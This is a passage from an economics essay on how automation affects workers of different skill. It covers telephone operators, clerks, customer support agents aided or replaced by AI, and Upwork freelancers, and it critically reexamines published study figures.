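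For the industry as a whole, the need for labour probably grew more slowly than the square of the number of telephones. Between 1902 and 1922, when operators still connected most calls, the number of US telephones grew sixfold but the industry's workforce only fourfold. Still, the order of adoption fits the idea well. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

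High wages had helped to bring in the power loom, but they explain little about when cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges. Cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, were no more likely to switch, even though AT&T's engineers complained about operators' rising pay and a shortage of suitable recruits. The timing depended partly on local managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

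### Why the change took decades

AT&T began experimenting with mechanical switches in 1902 and found that they saved little money and did not improve service. It recommended the switches for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in 1919. By then the technology had improved, but the company had also needed to redesign much of what surrounded the operator.

The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the ticket for the bill and helped callers who had the wrong number. Once she was gone, other people or machines had to do this work. Callers had also asked her for an exchange by name and then given a four-digit number. A dial had only ten positions, so AT&T assigned letters to them, which let callers dial the first part of the exchange's name.

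Feigenbaum and Gross build a model of this difficulty, in which all of a firm's other activities depend on one shared task, such as switching. Automating either the shared task or the activity lowers costs, but so does using the same technology for both. Suppose an activity costs 1.00 before any savings, each automated task saves 0.10, and matching technology saves 0.15. With everything manual, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the switching, it loses the benefit of matching and the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost drops to 0.65. A machine can therefore do its task more cheaply than a person and still lose the firm money until the firm changes the activities that depend on that task, and the firm has to pay for all those changes.

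Small exchanges had too few calls to justify the cost of automatic equipment until the equipment improved or the town grew. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in 1978, when about 2,000 people lived there. The Depression and wartime copper shortages explain some of the delay. AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably explains less, since the company could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher charges. State-run telephone services in Britain and Australia also took more than sixty years to automate their exchanges.

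### What skill could do in a standardised job

A subscriber wanted the right line quickly and had no reason to pay extra for a gifted operator, so in this respect an exchange was a median-reliant firm. The companies also hired narrowly, looking for high school graduates of about eighteen with good sight and hearing, a pleasing voice, quick hands and an even temper. Some gave aptitude tests. Operators were therefore probably more alike than the women who applied. Feigenbaum and Gross have no output figures for individual operators, so their work cannot show how widely skill varied among them.

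Even large differences in skill would have protected few telephone operators from automation. A cutover to automatic switching replaced the whole local switchboard, so a manager couldn't keep the best third of the operators on local calls and give the rest of the calls to the machine. The company compared the manual system with the automatic one, and the best operator's speed was only a small part of that comparison.

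Skill mattered more for the work that remained, because long-distance calls and enquiries were harder than local switching and companies wanted experienced operators for them. Based on the estimates in Feigenbaum and Gross, the number of female operators aged 16 to 25 fell by about 41 percent after a cutover, while the number over 25 fell by about 28 percent. Machines therefore replaced the simpler work first within an exchange, although across the country they were installed first in the cities where manual switching was hardest.

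Much of the fall in young operators could have come from unfilled vacancies, so the older workforce did not mean that experience made an operator's job safe. By AT&T's figures, up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would have 60 percent of its operators after one year and 22 percent after three. In practice, it needed temporary staff to keep the switchboards running until the cutover. The possibility that vacancies went unfilled also matters for the recent hiring of young workers.

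### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, a decade later. Many women changed their names at marriage, so the researchers linked their records using family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch. Where they could, they matched each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood. They then tested whether operators fared worse, relative to these neighbours, in cities that had a cutover than in cities that did not.

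Without a cutover, an operator was more likely than her neighbours to be working as an operator ten years later. The table shows the size of this difference and how much a cutover reduced it.

| Age at the first census | Extra chance without a cutover | Reduction after a cutover | Share of the extra chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17.2 points | 5.0 points | 29% |
| 21–25 | 24.6 points | 7.4 points | 30% |
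| 26 and over | 39.5 points | 13.9 points | 35% |

Older operators had the largest absolute losses because more of them would otherwise have stayed. As a share of those who would have stayed, losses were about the same in all three age groups. A stricter comparison, between each operator and her own matched neighbours, gives losses of 30, 33 and 30 percent. If age indicates experience, experience did little to keep an operator in her job.

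It also made losing the job more harmful. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Former operators who still worked were in occupations that paid roughly 5 percent less than those of comparable operators in cities without a cutover. This figure uses the typical pay of each occupation, since the census did not record individual wages until 1940. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later, 18 had been rehired by the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries.

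### The women who came after

To study later cohorts, Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that had a cutover by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, before and after the change. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mainly recruited from. The number of these women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a cutover.

The share of these young women with any job rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, so this estimate alone can't rule out that many of them went unreplaced. Changes in particular occupations are stronger evidence that other work replaced them. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in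 restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work at similar pay, while teenagers more often went into restaurant work at lower pay.

Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for the workers whom AT&T no longer hired. But in the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a cutover.

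The number of operators in the telephone industry nationwide rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, then fell to 153,000 in 1940. As with handloom weavers, employment grew during the first decade of replacement because the market was growing.

### Two kinds of clerk

Computers took over some of the tasks in a clerical job, rarely the whole job at once, and workers' pay then depended on which tasks those were. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled accounts, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Economists classed much of the work in both jobs as routine, meaning it followed explicit rules a programmer could write down.

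Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare how wages and employment then changed for each kind of clerk. The last column of the table multiplies the two changes to show roughly how much employers' spending on each kind changed.

| Occupation | Tasks computers took over | Work that remained | Wages | Employment | Implied total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing, basic arithmetic | Complex reconciliation, problem-solving | +39% | −32% | −5% |
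| Inventory clerks | Stock tracking, price calculations | Counting, stocking shelves | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Accounting software removed the easy part of accounting clerks' work. Fewer people could do what remained, so those who could were able to ask for higher pay. Scanners and inventory systems removed the difficult part of inventory clerks' work, so many more people qualified for it and competition held wages down. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, find more generally that wages rose and employment fell where automation eliminated inexpert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it eliminated expert ones.

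They measured expertise by vocabulary, counting a task as expert if its description needs specialised words that are rare elsewhere, and as inexpert if common words are enough. They applied this measure to the changing task lists of 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. The number of tasks had a separate effect, because losing tasks of any kind reduces the demand for workers, which lowers both wages and employment. A change in expertise instead alters the supply of people who can do the job, which moves wages and employment in opposite directions.

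Vocabulary is a clever measure because it applies equally to medicine and plumbing, but it must miss some skills. For example, calming an angry customer is difficult but can be described without technical terms. The measure also compares tasks, so it doesn't measure how much one accounting clerk differs from another.

The example of the two clerks is less clear than it first appears. Cheaper labour alone could explain the growth in inventory clerks only if employers increased employment by about 7 percent for every 1 percent fall in wages, which is hard to believe. Online retailers such as Amazon were building warehouses during these years, so demand for the work must have grown for other reasons too. The 39 percent rise for accounting clerks may also exaggerate what any one clerk gained, because average pay rises when the lowest-paid leave, even if nobody gets a raise. For example, if three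 clerks earn 10, three earn 15 and three earn 20, their average pay is 15. If the three lowest-paid leave, the average rises to 17.5.

Even so, the comparison illustrates the two rival predictions about who loses from AI. Accounting resembles the first, in which less able workers leave and the rest keep or increase their wage premium. Inventory work resembles the second, in which expertise earns less because newcomers can do the job. Both jobs were routine and changed by the same technology, but they differed mainly in which tasks computers removed, and that can change over time. Autor and Thompson expect that Amazon's robots, by taking over physical work, could make the remaining warehouse jobs scarcer, more technical and better paid.

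### Which workers lost earnings

Occupational averages can't show whether the highest-paid clerk in an office lost more than the lowest-paid one. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence because it follows individual Americans' earnings in Social Security records from the early 1980s. It compares each worker's pay with that of similar workers in the same industry and occupation.

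Kogan and colleagues distinguish labour-saving technology, which does a task in the worker's place, from labour-augmenting technology, which helps the worker do the task but may demand new skills. They had the language model GPT-4 sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They then picked out breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones, and measured how closely the text of each patent matched the text of each task. A match with routine tasks counts as exposure to labour-saving technology, and a match with non-routine tasks counts as exposure to labour-augmenting technology. Exposure varies over time and between industries, depending on when an industry's firms patented related inventions.

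The estimates below compare a worker at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the median, over the following five years.

| Type of technology and worker | Change in earnings | Change in risk of involuntary job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving, average worker | −2.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Labour-augmenting, average worker | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Labour-augmenting, top 5% of pay among peers | −4.2 points | +3.8 points |

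Workers' losses from labour-saving technology were similar regardless of their age, education or pay relative to colleagues. This is some evidence against the idea that machines replace the weakest workers first. It fits better with the earlier argument about cost per unit, which is that if pay is proportional to output, a cheaper machine undercuts strong and weak workers alike.

Labour-augmenting technology hurt older workers and the best paid. For workers in the lower half of the pay range, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet total employment and wages rose in the affected occupations, so the gains must have gone largely to new entrants. Kogan and colleagues' explanation is that skills are specific to a generation of technology. Someone who has spent twenty years mastering the old system has the most to lose when a new one arrives, while a beginner can learn the new one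 from the start.

Top earners' pay often falls back towards the average, which could produce the same pattern without any new technology. To account for this, the study compares highly paid workers with others of similar rank who were less exposed to the technology. Its labels are less reliable, because an invention that resembles a non-routine task may still replace the person who does it. A patent also does not prove that the worker's employer bought the machine. The study has to infer involuntary job loss from a change of employer combined with an unusually poor change in earnings. Relative pay is an imperfect measure of output, but it reflects rank within a job better than anything available for operators or weavers.

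### Adding scale, redesign and tasks to the threshold

The telephone case adds the cost of reorganising the work to the substitution threshold. Like the fixed cost in Banerjee and colleagues' model, it favours early replacement in large firms. Replacement then pays when

**daily gain per worker × number of workers × working days > cost of redesign**

In the earlier example, the employer gained 10 a day by replacing a worker. If redesign costs 50,000, a firm with five such workers gains 50 a day and needs 1,000 working days, about four years, to recover the cost. A firm with 500 workers needs ten days. Even if the large firm's workers are so good that replacing each one gains only 2 a day, it recovers the cost in fifty days. The large firm would then replace its workers first, even though they are better, because it has more of them. The effect was stronger at AT&T because the gain per subscriber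 also rose with the size of the city.

The clerks show a different problem with the threshold, which does not account for changes in the worker's job. If a machine takes over only some of the tasks, it changes who can do the rest and what they can charge. An exposure score based on routine tasks would have marked both kinds of clerk as vulnerable in 1980. To predict their pay, a forecaster would also have needed to know whether computers were about to remove the tasks that kept other people out of the job.

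## Customer support agents

AI changes a support agent's job differently when it helps with every task than when it takes over only the easy ones, and both have happened in customer support within a few years. In 2020 a large software company began giving its support agents an AI that suggested replies, and by 2025 other companies had AI that handled most customers on its own. Research on the suggested replies made the levelling effect well known, so customer support is a good place to examine whether the effect predicts anything about replacement.

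### An assistant trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent finding out what was wrong. The AI assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

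The assistant's developers started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents, for example, ask more questions before they offer a solution, but few could write down a rule for when to stop. A model can learn such habits from past chats. The assistant therefore passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else but gave the best agents little help.

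The company introduced the assistant gradually because two people ran all the training sessions, the budget capped the number of users, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's output after she got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it.

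Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of that difference arose because the agents who got the assistant were already better on average. After adjusting for this and for time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.30 issues an hour on a base of 1.97, or 15 percent. The 2023 working paper's estimate of nearly 14 percent is still quoted. Agents finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, but the share of issues they resolved stayed at about 82 percent.

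The study measured skill by ranking agents each month against others at the same employer on speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction. It averaged the three ranks, then averaged the result over three months so that one lucky month would count for less. Output rose by about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents. It rose by 0.5 issues an hour, or 36 percent, in the lowest fifth by skill, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9. With the assistant, the weakest agents were therefore almost as productive as the average agent had been without it.

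The top fifth of agents resolved no more issues per hour than before. They took on slightly more chats at once, but the share they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

To check whether weak agents were simply recovering from a bad few months, the study plotted raw output for the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents. Output in all three groups, including the top, kept rising after the assistant was introduced. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the raw figures also include ordinary gains from experience.

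Since the gain disappears in the top fifth of agents, the method from Benzell and Myers would rank the AI above roughly four-fifths of the staff. But the company could not have replaced those agents with it, because in normal operation the assistant made no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions it made. The study shows how an assistant can spread skill through a workforce, but it doesn't show what AI can do now, since the tool dates from 2020 and 2021.

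### What agents had learned when the assistant failed

New agents resolved about 1.8 issues an hour at first, with or without AI. Those with AI reached 2.5 an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it. The agents with AI might have learned the job faster, or they might have been copying replies they didn't understand.

Software failures helped show whether agents were learning from the assistant or only copying it. The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours, once because an engineer crashed it with a load test. During these outages, agents' chats were still 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the assistant, whereas agents who had only been copying would have been expected to return to their old speed. The improvement was small if the outage came a month after they got the assistant and larger after three months. It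 appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

The size of this improvement is doubtful. Chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working, and agents are unlikely to be faster without it. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier questions. The growth over time and the difference between agents who followed suggestions and those who did not are better evidence of learning.

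If new agents do learn in two months what used to take eight, an experienced agent's experience is worth less to the employer. This is a step towards commoditisation, even if nobody loses a job. The study has no data on individual pay, so it can't show whether experienced agents' pay premium shrank.

### Access and use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* reports an Alibaba experiment that assigned an AI assistant to customer support agents at random, so managers could not favour their better agents. It covered 5,940 agents on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them had the assistant and 3,045 did not. The agents typically had two or three chats open at once, about returns, refunds and similar problems, and the chats lasted less than eight minutes on average. The assistant suggested what the problem was and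 what to do about it.

Agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, although the whole chat was only 1.1 percent shorter. Their average rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. But just as many customers as before came back with the same problem within three days. The study's explanation is that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, however well the agent's messages are written.

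These figures measure the effect of access to the assistant, which agents did not have to use. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 29 percent of their chats, and 18 percent of these agents never used it. Comparing chats with and without AI would give a misleading estimate of the effect of use, because weaker agents used it more.

Random assignment makes a fair estimate possible. In the data on ratings, access raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 0.228. If access affected ratings only through use, then

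**effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184**

An agent who went from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them would gain an estimated 0.184 points. This estimate applies only to agents who use the assistant when they get access to it. As a check, the study tested for an effect on agents who had access but never used the assistant, and found no clear effect.

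A company that plans to give its support agents an AI assistant needs to know the effect of access, since some agents will ignore the assistant. The effect of use is closer to what the suggestions contribute, but it still depends on the agents who choose and edit them.

The table divides agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The ratings and use are for agents with access.

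| Earlier rating | Average before | Average during | Chats in which agents used AI | Estimated effect of access on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | 39.3% | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | 25.3% | +0.19 |
| Third | 3.27 | 3.41 | 21.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | 18.0% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | 18.3% | −0.28 |

The best agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest, which makes sense if they had less to learn from it. But they were hardly better at picking out its good suggestions. The top fifth of agents used a suggestion 19.7 percent of the time when the AI's diagnosis matched the problem the agent eventually recorded, and 15.5 percent when it did not. For the lowest fifth, the figures were 40.4 and 37.0 percent. Neither group filtered out many wrong diagnoses, although matching by category is a crude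 test of a suggestion's quality.

The study suggests that the assistant disrupted the best agents' way of working. It estimates that with full use, these agents would spend 27 percent longer away in other open chats and take 9 percent longer to reply. It also estimates that the share of customers returning within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. The increase in time away is only weakly significant.

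Chance could explain at least part of the fall in ratings. Each agent had only about 37 ratings in the earlier period, and individual ratings vary so much that an agent's average could easily be off by 0.3 points, so some agents were in the top fifth by luck. By a rough calculation, chance alone would lower the top fifth's average by about 0.15 points in the following month, close to the actual fall of 0.16, and raise the lowest fifth's by about 0.2.

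A comparison with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove this problem. The paper describes making this comparison, but its equation seems to adjust only for a daily trend common to all agents. The estimated effects are also suspiciously close to the treated agents' own changes, especially in the lowest fifth. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the lowest fifth's gain of 0.8 points, so the levelling is probably real. The harm to the best agents is less certain, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality at the top.

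### AI that answers alone

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial of remote agents who would log in to work much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna outsourced, so the recruits would take over from other people rather than from the chatbot,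 though many headlines called the hiring a failure of AI. Customer Experience Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and by November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025, while its quarterly revenue more than doubled. Computer Weekly attributes the reduction to Klarna not replacing people who left, although Customer Experience Dive also mentions layoffs. These totals cover every kind of work at Klarna and presumably exclude the outsourced agents, who competed most directly with the chatbot.

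Salesforce, an American business software company, uses its AI product, Agentforce, to answer questions on its help site. Because it sells Agentforce to other companies, its figures also serve as advertising. In mid-2025 VentureBeat reported that the AI resolved 84 percent of queries on its own and that the company had moved 500 support engineers to other work. But support cases had fallen by only 5 percent, so many of the AI's conversations must have been with customers who would otherwise have searched the help pages or given up rather than contacted a person.

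A few weeks later the chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced a far larger change: he said he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction.

A 44 percent cut in staff is hard to reconcile with a 5 percent fall in cases. If nothing else had changed, each remaining employee would have had to handle about 70 percent more cases, while the assistant in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised output by 15 percent. The figure of 4,000 is not a count of people whose work AI had taken over. Some of the 4,000 moved to other jobs in the company, and Salesforce adds in a 2026 account that it left other vacancies unfilled. The figure may also include staff who did not handle cases, or cuts made for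 other reasons.

AI's share of the work continued to grow. Fisher (2026) reports in *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* that the AI had handled 4 million inquiries by May 2026, twice as many as Salesforce's human agents. By September, Salesforce reported more than five million conversations, of which the AI had resolved over 63 percent.

That percentage is lower than the 84 percent of mid-2025, most likely because the company counted differently. "Resolved" can be defined loosely, since a customer who gives up and one who gets the right answer can both end a chat without asking for a person. Alibaba's measure, whether the customer returns with the same problem within three days, is stricter. Klarna reported a 25 percent drop in repeat issues, which is better evidence than its share of chats.

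Support is unusually well suited to AI that works alone because the customer does much of the checking. If an answer plainly fails, the customer asks for a person, and the company loses a few minutes and some goodwill. This lowers both the checking cost and the error cost in the substitution threshold. But customers can't always spot a wrong answer, particularly one about tax or a refund they are owed.

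### Simple contacts first

Simple customer contacts seem to have gone to AI first. Klarna's chatbot began with refunds, returns and payments. MarketBeat recounts early tests in which it accurately repeated existing documentation and quickly passed other customers to a person, which led the writer Gergely Orosz to describe it "basically as a filter" for reaching human support. Taobao already had a chatbot in front of its human agents when the 2024 experiment began, so the AI assistant being tested was helping people with problems the chatbot had failed to solve.

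Salesforce also says that AI takes routine tasks and people take complex ones. HR Dive reported in 2025 that the company kept human agents for calls that needed expertise and empathy. None of these companies has published figures on how hard the remaining work is, such as how long human agents spent on a case before and after AI took over the simple ones.

Suppose a team receives ten contacts, of which six take 5 minutes each and four take 30. That is 150 minutes of work, or an average of 15 minutes per contact. If AI takes five of the short ones, it handles half of the contacts but saves only 25 minutes, a sixth of the work. The remaining contacts average 25 minutes, so an agent who used to finish four an hour now finishes about 2.4. She is no less able, but a manager who looked only at her output would think she had become worse.

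The share of contacts a company automates can greatly overstate the share of agents it no longer needs. Automating the easier contacts would also make the agents' work harder on average, even if no individual problem became harder, because they would have fewer easy conversations between difficult ones.

AI may not be limited to simple contacts, however. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant shortened chats about common payroll and account problems by about 10 percent and chats about moderately rare problems by 14 percent. Agents already knew the answers to the common questions, while the model had been trained on enough examples of the rarer ones to help. A problem that one agent sees twice a year may appear thousands of times in a large company's records. What AI can take over may therefore depend more on how many examples of a problem are in the records than on how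 difficult people find it.

### Which agents lose their jobs

If demand for support stays the same, a 15 percent rise in output per hour means the employer needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work. The assistant makes the weakest agents better value at the same wage and the top fifth's pay premium harder to justify, so the levelling effect doesn't show that the employer should lay off the weakest agents.

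Managers at the company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay, so pay was only partly tied to output. If pay varied less than output, a cheap AI working alone would undercut the less productive agents first, although the assistant reduces their disadvantage while people still do the work.

Once AI handles whole contacts, the way a company assigns them affects which agents lose work. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave each chat to whichever agent was available, regardless of skill. If AI took the simple chats there, every agent would lose roughly the same share of work. The company would need fewer agents, but nothing about the AI would determine which ones it kept. Alibaba's system assigns customers partly by agents' past performance, although its best and worst agents received a similar mix of problems.

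As at the telephone exchanges, the company might not have to dismiss anyone. By industry estimates, 60 percent of contact centre agents leave each year, so a company that stopped hiring would lose 44 percent of its agents, the same share that Salesforce cut, in about eight months. Nobody would have a record of how skilled the people it never hired were. (Payroll records can show what happened to young support workers, but not whether they were weak ones.)

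The harder work that remains should favour people who are good at diagnosis, much as accounting software favoured clerks who could handle complex reconciliations. The former support engineers Salesforce profiles moved into jobs advising customers, and two of them had seven or eight years of experience. But companies choose which success stories to publish, and Salesforce published no comparison between the people who moved and those who left.

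At Klarna, outsourced agents were most at risk, facing competition from the chatbot and then from the new recruits. Klarna wanted well-educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs for the new role, which suggests that it expected the remaining work to need more ability. Yet it planned to replace the outsourced agents as a group, regardless of how good each one was.

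## Freelance writers, translators and designers

A company that wants fewer support agents has to dismiss people or wait for them to leave, but it can replace a freelance writer by not hiring her again. *AI's first substitution*, by the business payments company Ramp, gives this as a reason why AI affects freelancers before employees. The company pays no severance and follows no personnel procedure. Clients also tend to buy well-defined pieces of work, such as a blog post or a logo, rather than hire someone to fill a role. They already have to write a brief that a stranger can follow, and a chatbot can often follow it too. Companies can therefore avoid much of the kind of reorganisation that delayed automatic telephone exchanges for decades.

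Freelance work is also easier to study than most employment. Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces, shows clients each freelancer's past jobs, ratings and hourly rate, and researchers can use these records to compare freelancers with strong and weak reputations before and after AI arrived. But online marketplaces are a small part of the labour market, and, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, short individual contracts reveal little about how work changes inside teams and firms.

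### What ChatGPT did to the quality of writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report an online experiment from January and February 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to ChatGPT, and participants earned more money for higher grades.

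People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Those with access took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 18 percent higher. The differences between writers also shrank. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Among those with access, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while people who had done well kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes.

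The experiment showed the levelling effect again, but it also came close to testing replacement. A third of the people with access submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited it typically spent only a few minutes, and longer editing didn't bring better grades. On average, graders marked the users' work no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. A client who wanted this kind of text could have got equally good work from ChatGPT without hiring a writer.

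The tasks suited ChatGPT because they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using it in their jobs said it wasn't useful for their work, mostly because it lacked enough information about their customers or products. Writers who know a company's customers or products may be harder to replace than equally good writers who don't.

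Even when a client still hires a writer, the client may get most of the benefit from the time saved. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, finds that once clients use the same tools as workers, the faster time becomes the basis for the price. At a dollar a minute, a writer's fee for the task in the experiment would drop from 27 dollars to 16.

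### Who lost work on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly income by 5.2 percent relative to the others. Designers, image editors and artists had similar losses, of 2.1 percent in jobs and 5.2 percent in income, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. Because the losses were nearly the same for different workers at a different time, it is less likely that something other than AI caused them.

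A good record did not protect freelancers, and those with higher past earnings lost more. Hui and colleagues write that each extra 1 percent of past earnings went with a further fall of 0.5 percent in writers' jobs and 1.7 percent in their income, and INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) repeats these figures. The figures can't be right as worded, because a writer who had earned 10 percent more than a colleague would have lost about another 17 percent of her income, when the average loss was only 5.2 percent.

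The regression behind the claim uses a roughly logarithmic scale for both past earnings and current income, so a coefficient of 0.017 means that 1 percent more in past earnings went with about 0.017 percent less income. The table restates the estimates for freelancers with twice the past earnings, past jobs or hourly rate, and for those with Upwork's Top Rated badge.

| Freelancers compared | Writers' jobs | Writers' income | Designers' jobs | Designers' income |
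|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the past earnings | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.8% | −2.3% |
| Twice as many past jobs | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Twice the hourly rate | −0.7% | −2.9% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Top Rated badge | −2% | −8% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The extra losses are therefore much smaller than the published wording suggests, and the extra loss in writers' income is only weakly significant when skill is measured by past earnings. The badges and hourly rates also date from April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they may partly reflect its effects. Still, the table gives no evidence that good freelancers were safer than weak ones.

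### Did clients start choosing by price?

If AI makes writers or translators more alike, clients have less reason to pay for a strong record. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) look for this commoditisation among 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

The researchers divide what clients see on a freelancer's profile into four groups: self-description, education and experience, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They use a language model to turn the text into numbers, so they don't have to decide in advance which degrees or phrases matter. For each quarter, they fit a statistical model that uses this information to predict how many contracts each freelancer gets.

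Siddiq and Zhang then measure each group's importance by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the prediction changes when that group is added to the model, across every possible order of adding the groups. Suppose the average freelancer gets 2 contracts, and the model predicts 4 for a certain translator from her skills alone, 3 from her price alone, and 6 from both. Her skills add 2 contracts if they enter first and 3 if they enter after her price, so their importance is 2.5. Her price adds 1 or 2, so its importance is 1.5. The two values add up to 4, the difference between her predicted contracts and the average. With four groups, the calculation takes 16 models. Siddiq and Zhang use the logarithm of contracts, which lets them express changes as percentages.

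After ChatGPT's release, the importance of the three groups of skill signals fell by a combined 7.8 percent in translation, the most exposed category, relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by 1.1 percent. In the last year of the data, the fall was 10.1 percent and the rise was 1.8 percent.

Most of the 7.8 percent fall in the value for skill signals follows from arithmetic, because the four values have to add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed category fell by 7.0 percent. The figure therefore does not mean that clients pay 7.8 percent less attention to skill. Profiles also show people's occupations. If clients want fewer translators, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, and the value for skill signals falls even if clients choose among translators exactly as before.

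The rise in the value for price is more informative, because it runs counter to the fall in demand. But each quarter's model covers every category on Upwork, so if clients across the site came to prefer low prices more strongly, the value for price would rise in any category where freelancers charge less than average, with or without AI.

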